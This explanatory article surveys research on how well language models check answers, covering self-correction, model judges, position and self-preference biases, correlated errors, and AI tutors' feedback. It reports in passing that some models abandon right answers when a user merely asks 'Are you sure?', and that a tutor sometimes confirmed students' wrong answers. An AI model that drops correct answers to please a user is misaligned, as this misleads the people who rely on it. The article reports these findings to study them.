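In a solved 4 × 4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2 × 2 block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Solving the puzzle can mean trying a number, reaching a contradiction several cells later and going back. Checking a finished grid takes twelve simple inspections, one for each row, column and block. The difference in effort grows with the size of the grid, since no known method solves every large puzzle in a reasonable time.

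Mathematicians may take decades to find a proof, but if it is written in a formal language, a program can check it. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the program can check the steps without any information about how anyone found them.

A model that has not learned when a minor politician was born can't confirm "12 May 1871", because checking the date requires the same fact the model lacked when it produced it. Related facts may rule out a date, since someone who took office in 1880 was not born in 1871, but they can't show whether the birthday was the 12th or the 13th.

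### What a checker adds

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker (perhaps the same model with a different prompt) accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted answers is 54/70, or 77%. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, 54 of 86 accepted answers are right, which is only 63%. In general, for a model with accuracy a and a checker that accepts a share h of right answers and f of wrong ones,

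$$\text{accuracy among accepted answers} = \frac{a\,h}{a\,h + (1-a)\,f}$$

Wrongly accepted answers do the most damage on hard questions. If the model is right 1% of the time, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers to only 2.2%. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer raises it to 100% however poor the model is, although the model may need many attempts to produce an answer that the checker accepts.

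Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the benefit of checking as the generation-verification gap. A generator f writes many answers to each question, a verifier g scores them, and a rule w turns the scores into weights, such as 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. With J for average accuracy and û for the verifier's score,

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

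The first term is the accuracy of the reweighted answers, and the second is the generator's ordinary accuracy. If every question had a 60% chance of a right answer, the gap in the example would be 17 percentage points for the stricter checker and 3 for the laxer one. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the generator's chance of getting it wrong, which gives 17/40, or 43%, for the stricter checker.

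The gap measures whether a model can tell a better answer from a worse one to the same question, because the reweighting happens within each question. A checker that only recognised hard questions would have a gap of zero, even though it could raise accuracy among accepted answers by rejecting every answer to those questions.

Song and colleagues measured it in open models that had not been post-trained, drawing 128 answers per question. The table shows the results for the Qwen-2 family on real Google searches and 4 × 4 Sudoku.

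| Parameters | Accuracy on facts | Gap on facts | Accuracy on Sudoku | Gap on Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On factual questions, checking added almost nothing for models of any size. On Sudoku, it nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the others. So checking helps only if the model can do it reliably, even when the task is easy to check in principle. Many models that gained nothing on Sudoku did gain on school mathematics. Song and colleagues suggest that training text contains many worked examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku.

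Repeating the process helps less each time. When the researchers trained models on the answers the models had accepted, then had them generate and check answers again, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models kept rejecting correct answers that they rarely produced.

### Facts a model recognises but can't recall

A result in *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies the near-zero gap on factual questions. The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right answer themselves, much as people can often pick a name from a list when they could not have recalled it. Further training on unrelated facts quickly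 destroyed the models' ability to produce the answers, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model knows how often a particular fact appears in its training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore used topics that get very different amounts of written coverage: American share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify facts that had very little coverage. They could verify but not produce facts that had more, and could do both for facts that had a great deal. There was no year for which they could do both with lottery numbers.

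Basketball games from around 2013 fell in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but when asked to judge given scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model, judging each claim separately, would accept only the right one in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the rest, it would accept both or reject both.

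In the formula above, a checker with those rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. That figure is probably too high for a model checking its own mistakes, because the incorrect scores came from the researchers, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models judge their own answers less well than answers from elsewhere. This may explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap when they tested models on answers the models had written.

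More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to recall or overall verification, but it made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong. The smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, declined to answer most questions about little-covered facts but still judged answers that someone supplied. A student may therefore get a confident yes or no to "Was it 1998?" even when the model would have declined to answer "When was it?"

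A model may also accept an outdated answer as correct. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one. The models then produced only the new answer, but confirmed both when asked whether each was correct. New training text rarely states that the old answer has stopped being true.

### Correcting answers without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can find and fix their own mistakes. The models answered a question, then reviewed their answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the models decided for themselves whether to keep an answer. In another, the program stopped the process as soon as an answer matched the answer key.

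| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Accuracy fell in every case without the answer key but could only rise with it, because the models then had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. On the multiple-choice common-sense questions, continuing the process also showed the models that their previous choice was wrong. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had used answer keys in this way, which doesn't help people who don't already have the answers.

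The arithmetic explains why good models have so much to lose. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, write the effect of reviewing every answer as

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs and d the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that is right 90% of the time, repairs 30% of its errors and spoils only 4% of its right answers changes by 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.04 = −0.006. It ends up slightly worse, although it repairs errors at more than seven times the rate at which it makes new ones.

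Part of the benefit of self-correction in older experiments came from better instructions. In one writing task, the review prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer worked better than having copies of the model criticise one another's answers. GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of school mathematics problems right with one answer and 88.2% with a majority vote of nine. When three copies criticised one another's answers over two rounds, which also produced nine responses, they got 83.0% right.

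### What has changed since 2023

Reasoning models can check their work before they give an answer, for example by substituting a solution back into an equation or trying a second method. Training that rewards correct final answers should encourage the checks that catch errors. A reasoning model's first visible answer may therefore already include corrections, which leaves fewer errors for a later review to find. Extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact, though, as GPT-5.4's results on basketball scores illustrate.

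Rather than just prompting a model to check answers, developers can also train a verifier on answers marked right or wrong and use it to choose among a model's attempts. The verifier may be the same model or a separate one. Damani and colleagues trained a small model to state its confidence, but it reached an AUROC of only 0.69 even on familiar kinds of question. A checker at that level would still accept many wrong answers.

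Recent results show that reviewing a finished answer does less harm than it did in 2023 but corrects few errors. Chen and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off. On most tests of mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge, the review changed fewer than 1% of the answers that a program could read both before and after it. But on short trivia questions, reviews changed 11% to 19% of the answers and raised accuracy by about 1 to 5 points. On matched tests, models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed their answers more often than the larger models did, usually for the worse.

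Having models review only their low-confidence answers, to avoid some of the damage, hardly helped either. The smallest models changed enough answers for this filter to matter, but their confidence was too unreliable a guide. The larger models' confidence was more reliable, but they changed answers so rarely that the filter could improve almost nothing.

### When better formatting looks like correction

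These effects looked larger in the raw scores. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, appeared to rise by 14.5 points when the model reviewed its answers. But the marking program could not find an answer in about a fifth of the model's first responses, and it counted those as wrong. Some responses ran out of space before reaching an answer, and others copied a placeholder from the instructions. The review gave the model a second chance to write an answer in the right format.

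Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{changed answers}} + \Delta_{\text{newly readable}} - \Delta_{\text{newly unreadable}}$$

Only the first part compares two readable answers. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU it was 0.8 points out of the 14.5.

An unreadable response might have contained faulty reasoning that the review corrected, so the researchers ran a further test. They kept the text from before and after the review, added a request for the final letter, and allowed the model to output only a valid option. With every answer readable, the gain from the review fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. Formatting therefore explains most of the gain. The remaining points may be real corrections, or the request for a letter may itself have changed some answers.

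In another test, a 4-billion-parameter model had left some mathematics answers unreadable. Prompting it to complete the phrase "Therefore, my final answer is" produced the right answer in 63.5% of those cases, compared with 19.2% for the full review. In many of these cases, the model had already worked out the answer.

Formatting problems can also make a review look harmful. With prompts that often led to cut-off responses, reviewing its answers lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics by 21.3 points, including 12.3 points due to formatting. With repaired prompts, the score fell by 1.7 points. Some of the declines from 2023 could have a similar cause, although Huang and colleagues added formatting instructions to make automatic marking more precise.

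Most of this evidence comes from small models. Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger ones and found apparent gains of up to 27.5 points, but changed answers produced no net gain in any of the five tests. In four of those tests, however, too many answers were unreadable to meet the study's own standard. The safest conclusion is that a study reporting a gain from self-correction needs to show how many answers were readable before the review.

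### A bias towards its own answers

A model's check also depends on who appears to have written the answer. In a chat, special markers separate the user's messages from the model's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Mario Sanz-Guerrero and two colleagues used these markers to present identical answers either as part of the user's message or as the model's own reply. They then asked the models how likely each answer was to be correct.

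Six open models assigned higher confidence to an answer when it was presented as their own, on all three measures of confidence. The table shows averages on MMLU and a smaller check on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence, open models | Fall in ECE after relabelling | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points |
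| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points |
| Label from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" matches the average for verbal labels. By that measure, individual models varied widely, and Qwen3-30B gave its own answers 46 points more.

The remedy that follows from the experiment is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure. This requires no further training, and it improved calibration on average with every measure, as the table shows. It also helped on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options.

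The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the benefit of relabelling. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and many were ones the model would not have chosen. With so many wrong answers, anything that lowers confidence in all of them improves calibration. The models also remained overconfident after relabelling. Their confidence in a question's four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 135% and 243% depending on the measure, compared with 198% to 315% when the options appeared as their own. Lower confidence is more realistic, but it doesn't necessarily help a student tell a right answer from a wrong one.

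Seeing its earlier answer also makes a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question, received advice and answered again. It changed its answer 17.2% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. Copying the displayed answer doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a follow-up, the model gave a different answer from the one displayed 74.5% of the time when shown a wrong answer and 8.8% when shown its own.

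Debates produce a similar pattern over several turns. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy in pairs and privately rated their chances of winning. Their average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% by the end, even though the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. When a model debated a copy of itself and was told its chance of winning was exactly 50%, its confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Policy debates have no correct answer, so this is evidence about how models respond to opposing arguments, not about how well they check facts.

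### "Are you sure?"

Some models abandon their answers when a user expresses doubt, although a preference for their own answers might suggest that they would defend them. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning, then replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!" Neither reply gave any information about the question.

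In the table, "spoiled" counts right answers that became wrong, and "repaired" counts wrong answers that became right.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Spoiled / repaired | Right after "You are wrong!" | Spoiled / repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 / 7 | 166 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 / 6 | 114 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 9 / 10 | 49 | 93 / 11 |
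| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 6 / 12 | 77 | 14 / 18 |

Asking GPT-5.2 whether it was sure halved its accuracy, because it changed 54% of its right answers and corrected 9% of its wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro corrected 7 of its 31 wrong answers and changed only 2 of its 169 right ones. The question barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model changed 71% of its right answers when the user said the answer was wrong.

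The study has no control in which the user repeats the question, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between attempts. Such variation can't explain the large differences between the effects of the two replies. GPT-5.2 changed more than twice as many right answers to wrong ones after the mild question as after the flat contradiction, which suggests that the wording matters more than the strength of the objection.

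Training on human preferences is one likely cause. Saadat and Nemzer cite earlier research in which people, and the automated graders that imitate their preferences, sometimes favoured an agreeable wrong answer over a correct one. People also often ask "Are you sure?" because they suspect a mistake, so a model trained on ordinary conversations may treat the question as evidence of an error.

This seems to conflict with GPT-5.2's extra confidence in its own answers, but the two experiments involve different tasks. In one, the model rates an answer that nobody has questioned. In the other, the prompt expresses doubt and the model can write a new answer.

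A model can give up right answers when questioned even if it states more confidence in them than in its wrong ones. Saadat and Nemzer also asked models for their confidence from 1 to 100, adding it to the score for a right answer and subtracting it for a wrong one. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543. With 133 right answers and 67 wrong ones, it would have scored only 6,600 by stating 100 every time, so its average confidence must have been higher on right answers. It still gave up more than half of them when questioned. Gemini scored 13,795, but it would have scored 13,800 by always stating 100, so its score doesn't show the good calibration that Saadat and Nemzer infer from it.

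These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The four vary so much in how they react to doubt that a student can't tell what a changed answer means without knowing how that particular model reacts. "Yes, I'm sure" is also hard to interpret, since a model may be as likely to repeat a wrong answer as a right one.

### Checks from outside the model

An external check tests an answer without relying on the model's opinion of it. It can be an experiment, a source, a proof checker or a program that runs code the model wrote. The reader still needs an accurate report of the result.

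When a model tests its own idea in an experiment and writes up the outcome, the experiment may accurately measure how well the idea works, but a reader who has only the write-up is relying on the model's account of the result. If the write-up overstates the result, the reader can find out only by looking at the data or having someone else repeat the test.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026 passed a much stronger kind of check. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. A shape's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its corners, counted in edges along the shortest path. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that a shape with n sides in d dimensions has a diameter of at most n − d. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010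 with a shape whose diameter was about 5% above this limit. A weaker version remained open, which held that the diameter is always at most some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d.

An internal OpenAI model also disproved the weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company published the work on 24 November, with proofs checked in Lean. Lean is a formal language for mathematics and a program that checks proofs written in it. Within days the mathematician Gil Kalai (not the Adam Kalai who studies hallucination) announced the result on his blog under the title *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

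Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by Lean's rules, so the writer's confidence, fluency and reputation have no effect. In the formula for accepted answers, the share of wrong answers that pass is close to zero, so it doesn't matter how many failed proofs the model wrote first. *Scientific American*, reporting on OpenAI's separate proof about the equations of fluid flow, wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

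The main remaining risk is that the conjecture was mistranslated into formal language. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement, including its definitions of a polyhedron and a diameter, matches the conjecture. That is far less work than checking 57 pages of argument. Most questions that students ask can't be translated this way. A claim about the causes of a war can't be reduced to axioms, so checking it means finding a source and judging whether the source supports it.

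## Whether a model can judge answers written by others

The program Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no similar program can mark an essay. An inexpensive substitute is to have a second language model judge the answer. Developers already use these model judges, which grade or compare answers, to score benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience and to rank responses for post-training. Some teachers use them to give students feedback.

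### How a model judge works

A program builds a prompt from the question, one or two answers and a set of instructions. The instructions may include a reference answer or a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain. The model usually gives its reasons and then a verdict in a fixed format, such as "correct", a mark out of 100 or the letter of the better answer. The program extracts only the verdict.

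*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public law exams, has three language models from different developers mark each essay. Each model receives the case, the reference solution and the essay, and the final mark is the median of the three marks. To check whether the marks make sense, the researchers also submit the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts.

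Current models are much better judges than those of 2024, at least when they choose between two answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 with extended reasoning switched off. On 350 pairs of answers labelled for correctness, GPT-4o picked the right answer 67% of the time, GPT-5.4 81%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both 96%. Random guessing would get 50%. Choosing is easier than marking a single answer, though, because the judge only has to find the better of the two.

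On a second test, where the standard is experts' preferences, all 21 judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Norman and colleagues warn that such percentages include agreement by luck, and prefer Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is how often the judge and the experts actually agreed, and p_e is how often they would have agreed by luck alone. A kappa of 0 is therefore no better than luck, and 1 is perfect agreement. They report 85% agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro but a kappa of only 0.51, and attribute the difference to chance. But their own figure for chance agreement, about one third, would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.78, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference. The percentages leave out pairs that the experts called ties. If the kappas include them, ties may explain more of the difference than chance does.

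### With and without an answer key

A judge can't detect that an answer contradicts a document missing from the judge's prompt. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that didn't receive the passages found no error in the reply in three separate runs. When given the passages, the judge flagged the reply because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

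Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of giving a judge the source, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty answers a judge flags and the share of sound answers it does not flag. On one collection of claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so paying for a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source. On questions with a single right answer, giving the judge a reference answer also helped.

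A reference answer is less useful when many answers are acceptable. For news summaries, the judge did no better with only a correct reference summary than with nothing to check against (0.552 versus 0.565). Giving the judge the reference along with the original article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, perhaps because the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

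Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on its own ability to answer the question. Researchers tested this with 160 hand-written questions on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning, using models from 2024. A correct human-written key made a large difference only on questions the judge couldn't answer itself. When GPT-4o used its own answers as the key, its agreement with human markers on questions it had got wrong fell to a kappa of 0.14. With a correct key, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o could without one. The key must be correct, though, and 15 of the 40 original keys to the mathematics and reasoning questions, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or inconsistent.

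Judges don't always follow the answer key, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and instructed the judges to grade by them. The judges often graded by what they had learned in training instead. That could protect a student from a misprint in the key, but it also means a teacher can't rely on a judge to apply a definition that differs from the common one.

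When a model judge has a good answer key, its remaining mistakes may mostly be rejections of correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge's marks with human marks on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, wrongly accepted 0.9% and wrongly rejected 10.8%. This means it accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were less specific than the official answer. A student using this judge could mostly trust it when it marks an answer correct, but its rejections would be worth checking.

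Acting on a poorly informed judge's comments can be worse than getting no comments. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise texts that had to meet certain requirements, using feedback from a judge that had not been given those requirements. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was instead told to revise without any comments, the share rose from 84% to 87%, and with an exact list of the failures it rose to 90%.

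### Position, length and polish

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Researchers detect it by presenting each pair in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs this way. The most consistent, GPT-OSS-120B, contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, slightly more than the 50% expected from random choices.

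The direction of position bias varies between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of these, the model chose the summary shown second, whichever it was, and in one it always chose the summary shown first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either position. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds position bias mostly in pairs of similar quality, where a judge has little else to base its verdict on. A bias measured on such pairs therefore overstates the risk when one answer is plainly better.

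Norman and colleagues measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. This is a net figure, so a judge that favoured the first answer on some pairs and the second on equally many others would score zero. Qwen 3 8B also agreed with itself most often when it judged the same pairs again (0.992), so a judge can be very consistent and still biased. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

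Length used to be a serious problem, with judges favouring longer answers whatever their quality. In the 2026 tests, the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and don't claim that the bias has disappeared. Their measure also doesn't hold quality constant, so it could miss a preference for long answers if the longer answers in the test were slightly worse. Where length does affect verdicts, researchers can estimate its effect and subtract it.

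The effect of polish is harder to isolate because clear writing is often a merit. The reply about the second floor passed three times partly because it read like a cautious assistant's answer. The remedy was to give the judge the source, so that it had something besides the prose to assess.

### Preference for its own answers

Models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own, and models acting as judges tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. But a strong model's answers are often better, so choosing them often doesn't by itself prove that the model is biased.

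*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers to separate the two explanations. Eleven open models judged their own answers against those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Models that were better at answering the questions were also better at judging answers, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three subjects. On mathematics questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it voted for its own answer. When its own answer was wrong, it still voted for that answer 86% of the time.

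These figures are compatible because the model's own answer was seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses that answer in 94 of those 95 and in 4 of the other 5. Then 94 of the 98 times it chooses its own answer, or 96%, it is correct, but it fails to recognise 80% of its own errors. The first figure matters more for ranking models, while the second matters more to a student who has received a wrong answer and asks the same model to compare it with a classmate's.

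An 86% rate looks like favouritism, but a model that can't solve a problem may find any similar wrong answer convincing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured

$$\Delta = P(\text{vote for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's wrong answer})$$

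where the competing answer is the same in both cases. On reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, but only 6.5 points of that remained after the control. Across repeats of four earlier studies, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias survived. Gemma 2 9B kept an excess of 22.9 points on open-ended requests.

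Most of the judges' apparent preference for their own answers therefore came from difficulty with the question, and hiding an answer's author won't help a judge that can't tell whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers, while Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces the part of the preference due to authorship. Both results could be true if reasoning mainly helps the judge understand the problem. Most of these judge models date from 2024.

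### Why a second model is a weaker check than it seems

Using a different model as the judge avoids self-preference, but the judge catches errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
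|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Some agreement above the random baseline is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Whatever the cause, a checker that picks the same wrong option won't flag it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted any wrong answer it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were different.

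Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ separately and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \text{with } \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 4.8 percentage points, so both would accept 8.8%, more than twice as many.

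Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five collections of claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped little. With one kind of probe that reads the models' activations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims accepted by both fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

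Adding more judges runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth, when their errors have an average correlation of φ, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/4.13). On 1,000 items, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Their verdicts were compared with the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided about the sentences, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. But the best single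 judge also matched or beat the panel on two other sets of questions.

The pattern also appears when models mark with a rubric. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models marking health answers repeated 56% of another judge's mistakes, compared with the 28% expected if their errors were independent. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

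A student who puts the same question to two assistants learns most when they disagree, because at least one must be wrong. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, but much weaker evidence than two independent opinions would provide. Asking about the opposite claim can expose further errors, even without an answer key. For example, a model that accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" has made a mistake. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their outputs. The rest were consistent mistakes, where the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

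### When the answer is a student's

Marking a student's work is harder because the student's errors may differ from a model's, the right mark may be a matter of opinion, and the student will read the explanation as well as the mark.

Recent studies of law exams show how hard it is to tell whether a grader is right. In one example from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude both gave it 5.5, and Gemini gave it 6. The strictest examiner objected that the answer left out the decisive section of the law. The models also identified the omission but treated it as minor. Their close agreement doesn't show that they were right, since models often share errors. In *BenGER* (2026), a small study of German case solutions, a model passed a test of whether it could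 replace a human grader when people wrote the solutions, but failed when models wrote them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) also found that a model's marks differed substantially from the examiners' when models sat a Polish legal exam.

Feedback can go wrong even if the mark is roughly right. The University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, by Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane, describes SmartTest, a tutor they built on GPT-4 and tested in a criminal law course in 2023. Teachers supplied the questions and model answers, and the tutor was instructed to guide students with questions instead of giving them solutions. About 35 students took part in each of five rounds.

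In the first three rounds, students worked on short scenarios, such as whether an accused person was guilty of theft. Between 40% and 54% of conversations contained some incorrect or misleading feedback. The last two rounds used simple questions, such as the maximum sentencing discount for a guilty plea, and the share fell to between 6% and 27%. Sometimes the tutor confirmed a wrong answer before giving the right one. Its feedback could also be excellent on one occasion and wrong on another under identical conditions, so a teacher who tried it once would not know what students would get.

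Alimardani and Jane later replayed the failures with newer models, including GPT-4.5 from 2025, and found no consistent improvement. The test contained only cases that had gone wrong before, so it doesn't give an error rate for the newer models. GPT-4.5 is also old by now. In the University of Wollongong trial, 76% of students preferred SmartTest to having no practice, but only 27% would choose its immediate feedback over feedback from a human tutor a day or more later.

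Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, found a much lower error rate in statistics. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock exam of 38 tasks and received feedback from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had the correct solutions. Of the 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (7%) contained an error.

The two rates have different units, comments and conversations. If 7% of comments were faulty and each conversation contained eight comments, about 44% of conversations would include at least one faulty comment (1 − 0.93⁸), close to the rate in the law course. In Munich, the average student received 2.4 faulty comments over the exam. Errors were also more common when students needed help, with about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers being faulty, compared with 2.6% on right ones.

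Giving the model the solution didn't prevent these errors, because many came from misreading the task. In 34 cases, the model used the table from an earlier exercise to explain a question about quartiles. In another 30, it misread a variable for whether a household had children as the number of children. These two tasks accounted for well over a third of the faulty comments, while 13 tasks had none. A teacher who checked a few comments on each task would probably have found the worst problems.

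Better models should misread tasks less often, and the 2026 results for model judges suggest that they do. But those judges chose between finished answers, which is different from explaining a mistake to a beginner.

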